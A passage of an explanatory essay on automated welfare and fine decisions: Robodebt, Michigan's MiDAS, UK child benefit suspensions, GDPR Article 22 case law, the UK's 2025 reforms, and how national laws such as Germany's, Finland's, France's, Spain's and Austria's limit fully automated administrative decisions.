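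The Ombudsman found weaknesses in those earlier human decisions too. Providers often passed on only minimal, generic information about a job seeker. Services Australia assessed 3,820 people between July and September 2024 and found that 51 per cent were unable to meet the requirements their providers had set. In about 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had not disclosed before. In the cases the Ombudsman examined, the outcome depended most on how well job seekers could argue for themselves and how much they were willing to tell an official they had never met. A conversation can therefore uncover facts that the software doesn't have, but it works badly for someone who is ill or who is afraid to explain why they missed an appointment.

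The money may also stop before this conversation takes place. When a provider records a failure by someone in the Penalty Zone, the system suspends the payment immediately. People with fewer demerits first get five business days to explain themselves or reconnect. Since Services Australia rejected 27 per cent of the failures it investigated, many people probably lost access to their income for a time without good reason. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days.

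DEWR confirmed in its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that it accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government also announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who would consider people's circumstances before reducing or cancelling a payment. Jeremy Poxon of the Antipoverty Centre, a welfare advocacy group, told The Point that more staff at Services Australia would do nothing for people whose providers put their payments on hold. His objection is sound on this point, because providers and software can suspend a payment before the new staff see the case. The system produces about 2.7 million suspension notices a year.

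In August 2026 the head of the department, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for persistent failures would remain on hold until the necessary safeguards were in place. He expected them to resume in early 2027. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations under the reconnection rule, along with suspensions for people who refuse work. It had not yet finalised the Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for the use of technology that Parliament had ordered in 2022. The Antipoverty Centre and four other organisations objected that DEWR had not shown how its processes would prevent further unlawful decisions.

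DEWR has also changed its approach to compensation. Since October 2026 it has been inviting claims from people it identifies from its records as likely to be eligible. They still have to submit a claim, which can cover non-financial losses.

### Robodebt and the averaged fortnight

The TCF investigators had in mind an earlier Australian failure, popularly known as Robodebt. The government ran this scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It used the annual incomes that employers had reported to the tax office, but benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. If someone did not supply more detailed records, the program could divide their annual income by 26 and treat the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

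An example with simplified benefit rules shows how this creates a false debt. Priya earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 in a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit, so she correctly receives the full 13 × A$600 = A$7,800.

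Her annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. At that income, her benefit should have been A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200, when in fact she owes nothing.

If Priya had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while claiming, the same calculation would have been right. Her annual income would be A$26,000 in both cases, so an official asked to approve the debt would have needed payslips or bank statements to tell whether she was overpaid. Averaging also works worst for people who move in and out of work, who are especially likely to claim unemployment benefits.

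Under Robodebt, the people accused had to find these records themselves, sometimes years after they had left the job. According to Information Age, the scheme wrongly targeted 526,000 people. Recipients, lawyers and campaigners challenged the scheme for years, and in November 2019 the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal, and made 57 recommendations. It concluded that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". It also blamed poor design and the suppression of concerns. People inside government had doubted the scheme's legality, so the absence of caseworkers was only part of the failure. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation,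 in addition to A$112 million from an earlier settlement.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Robodebt's debt calculations and used software to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), introduced in October 2013, compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported, and sent a questionnaire to people whose records didn't match. The program could treat a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud, although some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. Claimants then faced demands for repayment and penalties of up to four times the disputed amount.

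Until 2015 the system made many of these findings without any human involvement, and they affected tens of thousands of people. After lawsuits and official scrutiny, the state reviewed the cases and reversed most of the findings that the computer had made alone. It also reversed a smaller but still large share of those that involved staff.

This comparison can't establish that people improve automated decisions, because nobody had assigned the cases to the two groups at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the computer alone handled people who never replied to the questionnaire, and 90 out of 100 of its findings against them were wrong. Staff handled people who did reply, and 45 out of 100 of the computer's proposals in those cases were wrong. If the staff approved every proposal, their error rate would be half the computer's, although they had not corrected a single mistake. If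 staff instead received the harder cases, the comparison would understate their contribution.

"Some human involvement" could also cover anything from interviewing a claimant to completing a form. A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money, since she may have been overpaid by mistake without committing fraud. To measure what the staff contributed, the state would have needed to know what the computer proposed in each case and which proposals the staff rejected. The comparison does show that some form of human involvement was not enough to make the fraud findings reliable.

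### Child benefit and missing return journeys

The UK case involved a much simpler inference. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit, and families generally lose it if they move abroad. In 2025 HMRC used Home Office travel records to look for parents who appeared to have left the country permanently. When the records showed a departure but no return, HMRC suspended the payment and asked the parent to prove that the family still lived in the UK.

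A missing record of return can mean that the data are incomplete. A family might fly from Belfast to Spain, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the open Irish border. British records would then show their departure but not their return. Other people book a flight and never take it. Press reports about families in Northern Ireland made the problem public in autumn 2025. HMRC had suspended payments to thousands of families across the UK, many of whom had never moved away.

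HMRC could have tested the inference against its own payroll records, which show whether a parent who has supposedly emigrated is still earning a wage from a British employer. This check would not have covered parents without paid work, so HMRC would still have had to contact some families, but it could have done so before stopping the payments.

### Who had to prove what

In Robodebt, MiDAS and the child benefit suspensions, the agencies treated a gap in their data as evidence against the claimant. An annual income total didn't show when someone had worked, an unanswered questionnaire didn't show why they hadn't replied, and a missing arrival record didn't show where they lived. Nobody had to fill the gap before the sanction took effect. Under the TCF, officials did ask about the facts before they cancelled a payment, and they often changed their minds. But they did not decide whether the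 penalty was appropriate.

All four systems left claimants to prove their case, often after the money had stopped. In the TCF this is partly because the law requires a job seeker to satisfy the decision-maker that she has a reasonable excuse. The other agencies created much of the burden by acting on weak evidence and waiting for claimants to respond. Another check would take an agency some staff time or a search of a second database, whereas a claimant may need payslips from an employer that has closed, or proof that she came home from a holiday. Since few people appeal, an agency that waits for objections also learns of only some of its mistakes.

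Adding a human reviewer would not have solved these problems unless the reviewer's job included the judgment that the automated process skipped. The Australian official who recorded "no reasonable excuse" had spoken to the job seeker and could reject the alleged failure, but nobody asked her to decide whether to cancel the payment. An official who approved Robodebt debts from annual totals, or child benefit suspensions from travel records alone, would have had even less to judge. The agencies needed someone to obtain the missing fact or make the skipped decision while the claimant was still being paid.

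## Article 22 of the GDPR and penalties decided by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR is the EU's main legal limit on fully automating enforcement decisions. It gives everyone the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

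In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the credit agency involved, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a "right". It therefore protects a claimant whether or not she objects to a machine-made decision. Unless an exception applies, a benefits office that uses a program to stop payments breaks the law the first time it does so, even if nobody complains.

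### Applying the conditions to three sanctions

According to the CJEU, Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The table shows how these conditions apply to a parking fine, a benefit suspension and a fraud flag (a mark that software puts on a file it rates as suspicious).

| Condition | Parking fine | Benefit suspension | Fraud flag |
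|---|---|---|---|
| A decision | Yes, the fine | Yes, stopping the payment, even for a short time | Only if what happens next depends heavily on the flag |
| Solely automated | Yes, if the program sends the fine itself; disputed if an official clicks "yes" after a glance | Yes, if the program stops the payment and officials look at the case later | Yes for the flag, though an investigator may decide what to do about it |
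| Legal or similarly significant effect | Yes, the driver owes money | Yes, the claimant loses money the law entitles her to | None if an investigator finds nothing and closes the file; significant if the flag leads to a suspension |

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but Recital 71 in its preamble states that the term may include "a measure", and the CJEU interprets it broadly. An agency that suspends payments while it waits for a claimant's documents would therefore struggle to argue that the suspension is only a precaution and not a decision, since the claimant can't use the money for rent in either case.

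A small fine also seems to meet the third condition, because even a €30 fine creates a debt that the city can enforce. A city might argue that a legal effect must also be serious, since Article 22 requires other effects to be "similarly" significant, but the article sets no minimum amount for legal effects.

Agencies have the most room to argue about the word "solely" in Article 22. In the nine Dutch municipalities with scan cars, an official approved every fine, so the cities could say that the article didn't apply. Whether looking at a photograph for two seconds is enough depends on the test for meaningful human involvement, which a later section covers.

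### Fines that follow a fixed rule

Suppose a camera records a car at 62 km/h where the limit is 50. A program finds the owner in the vehicle register and sends her the fixed fine for that speed. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 covers a decision of this kind, made without predicting her behaviour or judging her character.

Those who say Article 22 doesn't cover an automated speeding fine can point to Recital 71, which describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as health, reliability or economic situation. The CJEU repeated this description in SCHUFA when it explained what risks Article 22 guards against. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, also limited its equivalent rule to processing intended to evaluate personal aspects. On this reading, comparing a car's recorded speed of 62 with a limit of 50 doesn't evaluate any personal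 aspect of its owner.

The wording of Article 22 favours the opposite view. The article omits the 1995 limit and covers automated processing "including profiling". Profiling is the GDPR's term for using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, so the word "including" would make little sense if Article 22 covered nothing else. A recital can help interpret an article, but it can't exclude cases that the article's wording covers.

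The Article 29 Working Party, the body of EU data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, discussed speeding fines in its guidelines on the GDPR. It described a fine based purely on camera evidence as automated decision-making that doesn't necessarily involve profiling. The fine would involve profiling if the amount also depended on the driver's habits over time, such as repeat offences. A European city that copied New York's bus-lane fines, which rise with each violation, might therefore be profiling drivers even though the rule is simple.

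SCHUFA didn't settle the dispute, because a credit score plainly evaluates a person, so it falls under either reading. The broader reading seems to me to fit the wording better, but a city could still defend the narrower one in court.

Under the narrower reading, the city would still need accurate data and a lawful basis for using them. But the GDPR would not require a specific law authorising the automation, or give the driver a right to have a person look at her case. One defence of this is that a fixed rule is easy to check. The Dutch parking fines give reason to doubt that defence, because in many of the wrong ones the plate was read correctly but an entitlement was missing from the register.

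The dispute matters less for benefits, where a seemingly simple rule often involves a judgment about the person. A program that treats a missing return flight as evidence of emigration is analysing someone's "location or movements", which the GDPR lists under profiling. Robodebt's averaging estimated each claimant's economic situation, which would also have counted as profiling in the EU.

### When a score is itself the decision

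A fraud flag usually comes from one system and the sanction from another, sometimes in a different organisation. The SCHUFA case concerned the same division in banking. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

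OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only sent information to lenders. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged the rejection before a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

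The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The score was a product of profiling, and the way banks used it significantly affected OQ, the loan applicant.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring to OQ. The bank might have to explain it, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

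This reasoning carries over easily to sanctions. In a hypothetical case, a city pays a contractor to score housing benefit claims for fraud. In one year, the contractor flags 500 claimants as high-risk, and city officials suspend payments to 490 of them. Under SCHUFA, the score would probably count as the decision, even though an official signed every suspension. If the officials instead called all 500 claimants and suspended 200 payments because of what they learned, it would be much harder to call the score the decision.

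Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* similarly says that people may have taken part in the banks' lending decisions but followed the score nearly every time. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, lists local government among the fields where automated decision-making has become established.

The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and 490 out of 500 is an easy case. Careful review can also produce a high rate of agreement. If 98 per cent of the flagged claims were fraudulent, careful officials would suspend about 98 per cent of the payments. Records of what officials checked would help an agency show that they reached their own conclusions.

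It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies inside a single agency. The CJEU stressed that OQ's case involved three parties and that a narrower reading of Article 22 could allow the law to be circumvented. When one department both calculates the score and suspends the payment, the claimant at least knows whom to ask. A court might then consider only whether the official played a meaningful part in the suspension.

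### What the agency has to explain

People affected by a decision under Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU considered what this requires in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the person this information, and a court in Vienna then asked the CJEU what the company had to provide.

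The CJEU judgment, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, entitled the customer to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. People are not entitled to the algorithm itself, and a page of formulas would not be a sufficient explanation. The court suggested that it might help to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

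If the company thinks the information contains a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A supplier of fraud-detection software therefore can't withhold information just by calling its model confidential, as SCHUFA had tried to do with OQ.

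A useful explanation of a parking fine could be two sentences long. The city could tell the driver that a camera read her plate at 14:05 on a named street, and that the parking register showed no payment or permit for that plate at that time. A driver who had never been there would suspect a misreading, and one who had paid could check her app for a mistyped plate.

Explaining a fraud score is harder. "Our system rated your claim as high risk" gives the claimant nothing to dispute. If the office tells her that the score rose because her file lists two addresses, she can reply that she moved house in May.

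The GDPR gives people a right to information about the software's logic when Article 22 covers the decision, although the words "at least in those cases" leave open whether they have it in others. An agency that adds human sign-off may therefore claim that Article 22 no longer applies and that it doesn't have to explain the logic. This gives agencies a reason to prefer a nominal reviewer to none. The person sanctioned could end up with less information than under full automation, and still get no real review.

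### Why public sanctions need a law

Legal authorisation is the only one of the three exceptions that fits most public sanctions. The contract exception doesn't apply to penalties such as public parking fines, which don't arise from a contract. Consent doesn't help either, since few people would agree to a penalty in advance, and a claimant who depends on a benefit can't freely refuse what the benefits office asks her to accept.

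An online marketplace that suspends a seller's account might argue that the decision is necessary to perform its contract with her. If it relies on this exception or on her consent, Article 22 requires it to let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the suspension.

If a law authorises automated decisions, it must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, and Article 22 leaves the details to that law. In SCHUFA, the CJEU used Recital 71 to determine what these measures must include. The table lists them, with examples of what they could mean for Marta's €100 penalty for a late tax return.

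| What the law must require | What it could mean for Marta |
|---|---|
| Appropriate mathematical or statistical methods | The program counts the days correctly and takes agreed extensions into account |
| Measures that keep the risk of error low and correct inaccurate data | The tax office tests the program and corrects a wrongly recorded filing date |
| Data security suited to the risks | Outsiders can't read or change her tax file |
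| Prevention of discriminatory effects | The office checks whether the program wrongly penalises one group more often, such as people with foreign addresses |
| At least a right to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision | She can send the hospital's letter to an official who has the power to cancel the penalty |

Under these safeguards, the law can allow a program to charge Marta without anyone looking at her case first, as long as she can get a person to consider it afterwards. That may be tolerable for a €100 charge that she can postpone paying. Later review helps much less when someone's benefit stops on Monday and they reach an official three weeks later.

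A general power to impose fines is probably not enough to authorise automation, because Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly authorised" by law. It gives the monitoring and prevention of fraud and tax evasion as an example. Several countries have written express permissions into their administrative or tax codes, and the next section compares them.

The authorising law also has to cover the relevant step in the process. Germany had a provision on credit scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was a valid exception, because it regulated how lenders use a score but not how an agency creates one. The National Law Review reported that the CJEU left that question to the German court. A legislature that lets a benefits office act on fraud scores might therefore also need to authorise their calculation.

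Even with such a law, the agency must follow the rest of the GDPR. Its data must be accurate, and it may not collect more than it needs. An automated decision may use sensitive information, such as data about health or religion, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases.

This restriction can hinder attempts to make a program fairer. A program that automatically excused Marta because she was in hospital would have to process health data. A parking system that recognises disabled permits arguably processes health data too. The authorising law would need to provide for the exemption as well as the fine.

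### Traffic offences and the rules for police

The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted together with the GDPR in 2016, applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors and other competent authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences, or to carry out criminal penalties. As a directive, it sets requirements that each country has to write into its own law.

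Article 11 of the Directive requires countries to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law can authorise exceptions, but it must provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. There is no exception for contracts or consent. Because the legal effect must be adverse, a program may drop a case against someone without such a law, but fining her would require one.

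Traffic offences are hard to classify because some countries treat speeding as a minor crime and others as an administrative offence. "Criminal offence" has a common meaning in EU law, which depends on the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty as well as the country's own label.

In a 2021 judgment on Latvian penalty points, the CJEU treated traffic offences that lead to points as criminal, even though Latvian law classified them as administrative. It still applied the GDPR, because the road safety agency that made drivers' points public was not acting as a law-enforcement authority when it did so. Two bodies can therefore hold data about the same speeding offence under different rules.

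The same camera on one of Rotterdam's scan cars could photograph two illegally parked cars within a minute, and the two fines might fall under different rules. The GDPR applies to the city's fines for unpaid parking, which are tax assessments, but the Directive may well apply to fines for parking on the pavement, which is a traffic offence.

A driver who gets a fully automated fine needs much the same protection under the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive: a law that authorises the fine and a person who can reconsider it. She may have more trouble getting an explanation under the Directive, because its right of access doesn't mention the logic of an automated decision. The CJEU based its ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on the GDPR's wording, so the ruling doesn't automatically apply to a police fine.

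### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, in its own law after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as it provides certain safeguards.

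Article 22C applies to significant decisions based on personal data and made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell people about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22A requires the organisation to consider how far profiling produced the decision when it judges whether human involvement was meaningful.

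The old restriction still largely applies to sensitive data. An organisation may fully automate a significant decision based even partly on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to all the data processing behind the decision, or if the processing serves a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Organisations also may not fully automate such a decision if they rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for using data for purposes on an approved list.

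UK data protection law therefore no longer requires a law that specifically permits a council to automate a penalty. The council must still have the power to impose the penalty, and other duties in administrative law still apply.

The child benefit suspensions of 2025 relied on travel records, which are not usually sensitive data in the legal sense. If HMRC let software stop payments on the basis of such records today, the new articles would not require a law authorising this. HMRC would have to tell parents about the suspension and give them a way to reach an official. Article 22C does not require HMRC to check its payroll records first, although HMRC's general duty to use accurate data might.

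Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may issue regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful, and could set either a strict standard for reviewers or a very weak one. Regulations may also specify which decisions have a similarly significant effect. They can add to the safeguards in Article 22C, but the power over safeguards can't be used to amend that article. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations.

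Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 now contain parallel rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies. They cover only decisions with adverse effects, and they allow a fully automated decision based on sensitive data only with explicit consent or where the law requires or authorises it. The police can also withhold the usual safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, so a person can review it even if the suspect doesn't know about it.

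Parliament chose a weaker test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an intelligence service gave an official 48 hours to veto each decision, as in the earlier tax example, a decision she never opened would not count as entirely automated, because she had the opportunity to stop it.

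### The proposed EU rewrite

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Its *Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* (2025) described them as "technical amendments" that would bring immediate relief to businesses, public administrations and citizens.

The proposed text drops the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It permits a fully automated decision "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. It also changes the contract exception, which would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces this wording, along with the Commission's explanation that it would provide greater legal certainty.

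Suppose a delivery company's software closes a courier's account for suspected fraud. Under the current text, the courier can argue that full automation wasn't necessary, because the company could have asked an employee to check. The proposal would remove that argument, although the company would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should also choose the least intrusive one.

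The change would make little direct difference to public sanctions. The exception for decisions authorised by law would keep its current wording, so a city would still need a law with suitable safeguards before automating its fines.

Even law firms that advise businesses disagree about how much the proposal would change. Bird & Bird's *The Data Omnibus* calls it "minor flexing" of the rules, while Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection* expects it to "significantly alter" the EU's approach. They differ partly in emphasis. The prohibition would remain, because the words "only where" would still rule out every decision outside the list. But a company could rely on the contract exception more easily, and a court might interpret a list of permissions more generously than exceptions to a right.

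EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, argues that the new approach to necessity would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects more generally that the Commission wants to change important GDPR protections without apparent need.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor took a position between the two sides. Their joint opinion of February 2026 supported clarifying the exceptions, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. But Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports that they wanted the wording to preserve the prohibition in principle that the CJEU had recognised. Keeping the prohibition would address the main worry about dropping the word "right", though it would not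 by itself bring back the courier's argument.

Member states seem to have abandoned the change early in the negotiations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) concluded that the Council, which represents the national governments, had apparently removed it from its first compromise text that February. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries of the main GDPR changes in that position by the Society for Computers & Law and the law firm Lewis Silkin do not mention Article 22, which suggests that the governments still want to leave it unchanged.

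The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS counted more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the GDPR part of the package. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the current ones, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which cites the privacy group noyb. Parliament could still bring the rewrite back but would have to persuade the Council to accept it. In the meantime, the existing Article 22 remains in force.

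## What national administrative law lets a machine decide

The GDPR lets national law authorise fully automated decisions but leaves each country to choose which ones. Germany and Finland mostly limit automation to cases that don't call for judgment, while France restricts the kind of software that may be used. Sweden, Spain and Austria give public bodies broader permission to automate decisions. In the UK and Australia, many statutes give powers to an officer or a minister, so courts first had to decide whether a computer could use those powers.

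### A specific law and no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if another legal provision allows it and the case involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", according to Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*.

Discretion concerns what an authority does once somebody has broken a rule. A margin of assessment concerns the earlier judgment of whether the rule applies, and exists where the courts largely accept the authority's view, as they do with the mark for an oral examination. A vague word in a statute doesn't create such a margin by itself, because German courts usually decide for themselves what a word like "reasonable" means.

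Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* is one law that gives the necessary permission. It lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices without an official's involvement, again only where there is no discretion or margin of assessment. The fee is a flat rate, so in most cases a program needs little more than an address and a payment record.

A 2016 act to modernise tax procedure introduced section 35a. According to the Hessischer Landtag (2018), the parliament of Hesse, the federation added fully automated decisions to its general, tax and social security codes together to keep the three as uniform as possible. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, notes that most German states have since adopted section 35a. She also describes a looser test in the tax and social security codes, which let an authority automate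 a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can supply that reason by writing in a free-text field on the tax return, which sends the return to an official.

The general code has a similar safeguard. Under the state's version, in a bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, an authority that uses automatic systems must consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss. If Marta sends in her hospital letter, the office can't ignore it just because the program has no field for it. German authorities must normally hear people before deciding against them, but section 28 of the federal act lets them skip the hearing when they issue decisions with automatic systems, so Marta may have to act quickly.

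Section 35a doesn't cover speeding fines and other penalties for regulatory offences, which follow a separate code. To automate other sanctions, a legislature can remove the discretion from the law. The 2016 reform did this for some late tax returns. German tax offices may choose whether to impose a surcharge on a return that is a little late, but they must impose one if an annual return arrives more than 14 months after the tax year ends, with a few exceptions. A program can apply the mandatory rule much more easily. Under that rule, officials can no longer choose to let someone off, although the office can still extend the deadline retroactively.

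A bill in Bavaria's parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag, would go further and allow fully automated procedures and the use of artificial intelligence in general, subject to other legal requirements. An authority could then automate a decision unless a rule prohibited it, whereas section 35a requires a rule that permits automation.

*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) added limits on automated decisions to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act. It defines an automated decision as one that closes a case without a person checking and approving it. An authority may use such decisions when nothing in the case needs case-by-case judgment, or when an official has already assessed the parts that do. In Marta's case, an official could read the hospital letter and record whether the excuse was reasonable, and the program could then complete the decision.

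The Finnish program must also follow rules that the authority has drawn up in advance from the applicable law. The legal researcher Hirvonen (2023) described the reform as limited to rule-based automation. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, uses no learning systems for its automated decisions and gives officials the cases that need individual assessment.

In Finland, an authority may automate a decision only if the program simply grants what the person asked for, or if the person can have the authority reconsider the whole decision free of charge. A human must decide that request for reconsideration. An authority therefore can't use these rules to automate sanctions that people can only challenge in court. The authority must also state in the decision that it was automated and where to find the formal decision to start using the system.

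A special law later relaxed the ban on automated reconsideration for customs. Since January 2024, Finnish Customs has been able to use a program to grant requests for review that contain a new claim or new evidence, but an official must issue any decision against the customer. This exception seems sensible because a program that can only grant requests can't wrongly reject them.

None of these conditions apply if the software only prepares a draft. PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, says that drafting a decision for an officer isn't automated decision-making under the act. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, an office could avoid the safeguards by having someone approve every draft.

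### Limits on the kind of software

France's 2018 data protection law widened the government's power to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, the court that reviews French statutes, arguing that authorities would give up their power of judgment. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the new power because the law let an authority use an algorithm to assess someone's situation only under rules and criteria the authority had defined in advance.

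By the same reasoning, the Council held that an authority must understand its system and how the system changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled her case. The authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

This doesn't clearly ban every system that has learned from data. Suppose a tax office trains a fraud model on 200,000 old returns, tests it and then freezes it. Because the model no longer changes in use, the office could argue that it has validated the rules. The office would still have to explain the result to each taxpayer, which may be impossible if the score depends on hundreds of features in combination. If the system instead retrained itself every night on the latest returns, someone would have to validate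 each new version.

French law also bars an authority from relying on an algorithm alone if it would have to keep the algorithm's main features secret, or if the processing involves sensitive data. Article 47 of the Data Protection Act forbids it to decide an administrative appeal solely by automated processing. A program could therefore issue Marta's first penalty, but a person would have to take part in deciding her objection.

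### General permission

Sweden's rule is the shortest. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, a decision can be made by one official, by several together, or automatically. The section does not list which cases are suitable for automation, exclude discretionary decisions or restrict the software used.

An automated Swedish decision must still meet the act's other requirements. The authority must investigate a case as thoroughly as its nature requires, and must usually give reasons when a decision affects someone significantly. An office that charged €100 for every late return without considering excuses could breach the duty to investigate, even though section 28 allows automated decisions. Sweden leaves authorities and courts to work out such limits case by case, whereas the Finnish legislature wrote them into law.

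Spain also gives a general permission, but requires authorities to name who is responsible for the system. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines automated administrative action as an act carried out entirely by electronic means without the direct involvement of a public employee. Before automating an action, the authority must designate the bodies that will specify, program, maintain and supervise the system, check its quality and, where appropriate, audit the source code. It must also name the body that answers legal challenges.

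Spain then built a procedure for labour-law penalties on this foundation. Royal Decree-law 2/2021 and Royal Decree 688/2021 allow the Labour Inspectorate's system to issue an infringement report without an inspector. If a restaurant registers a new waiter with the social security office five days after he started work, the system compares the two dates and issues a report with a proposed fine.

If the employer responds by disputing the facts, arguing that the report describes them inadequately or claiming that it can't defend itself properly, an inspector must examine the file. The report only proposes a fine, which the labour authority then imposes, so the process isn't fully automated. But an employer that never replies may have to pay even though no inspector has considered the facts. Of the laws compared here, Spain's comes closest to a complete statutory scheme for penalties initiated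 by a machine.

Austria only recently dropped its requirement that a person approve every written decision. Its General Administrative Procedure Act required this even when software produced decisions in large numbers, according to the government's notes to its June 2026 bill (Parlament Österreich, *Erläuterungen*). The lower house passed the bill on 23 September 2026 (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026), and the upper house approved it on 8 October (APA-OTS, *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

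The government's bill, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert*, lets the highest authority in each field list the matters that a program may decide alone. If that authority hasn't made a list, the authority handling the cases can do so, unless another law prevents this. A district office could therefore authorise its own automation, so the check is weaker than in Germany, which requires a separate legal provision.

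The matter must be suitable for automated decision, given its facts, the legal questions it raises and the current technology. The authority must be able to trace how the system works, to test it and document the tests before use, to intervene in the process, and to keep checking that the decisions are lawful. An automated decision must be labelled as such, but it carries no official's name.

According to the bill's notes, a decision is fully automated if software generates its content and no official checks and confirms it before it goes out. Spot checks don't change this, and neither does having an official type in the data. A decision falls outside the new rules only if an official examines the draft comprehensively and then approves it. An official who approves drafts without reading them would probably not meet this requirement.

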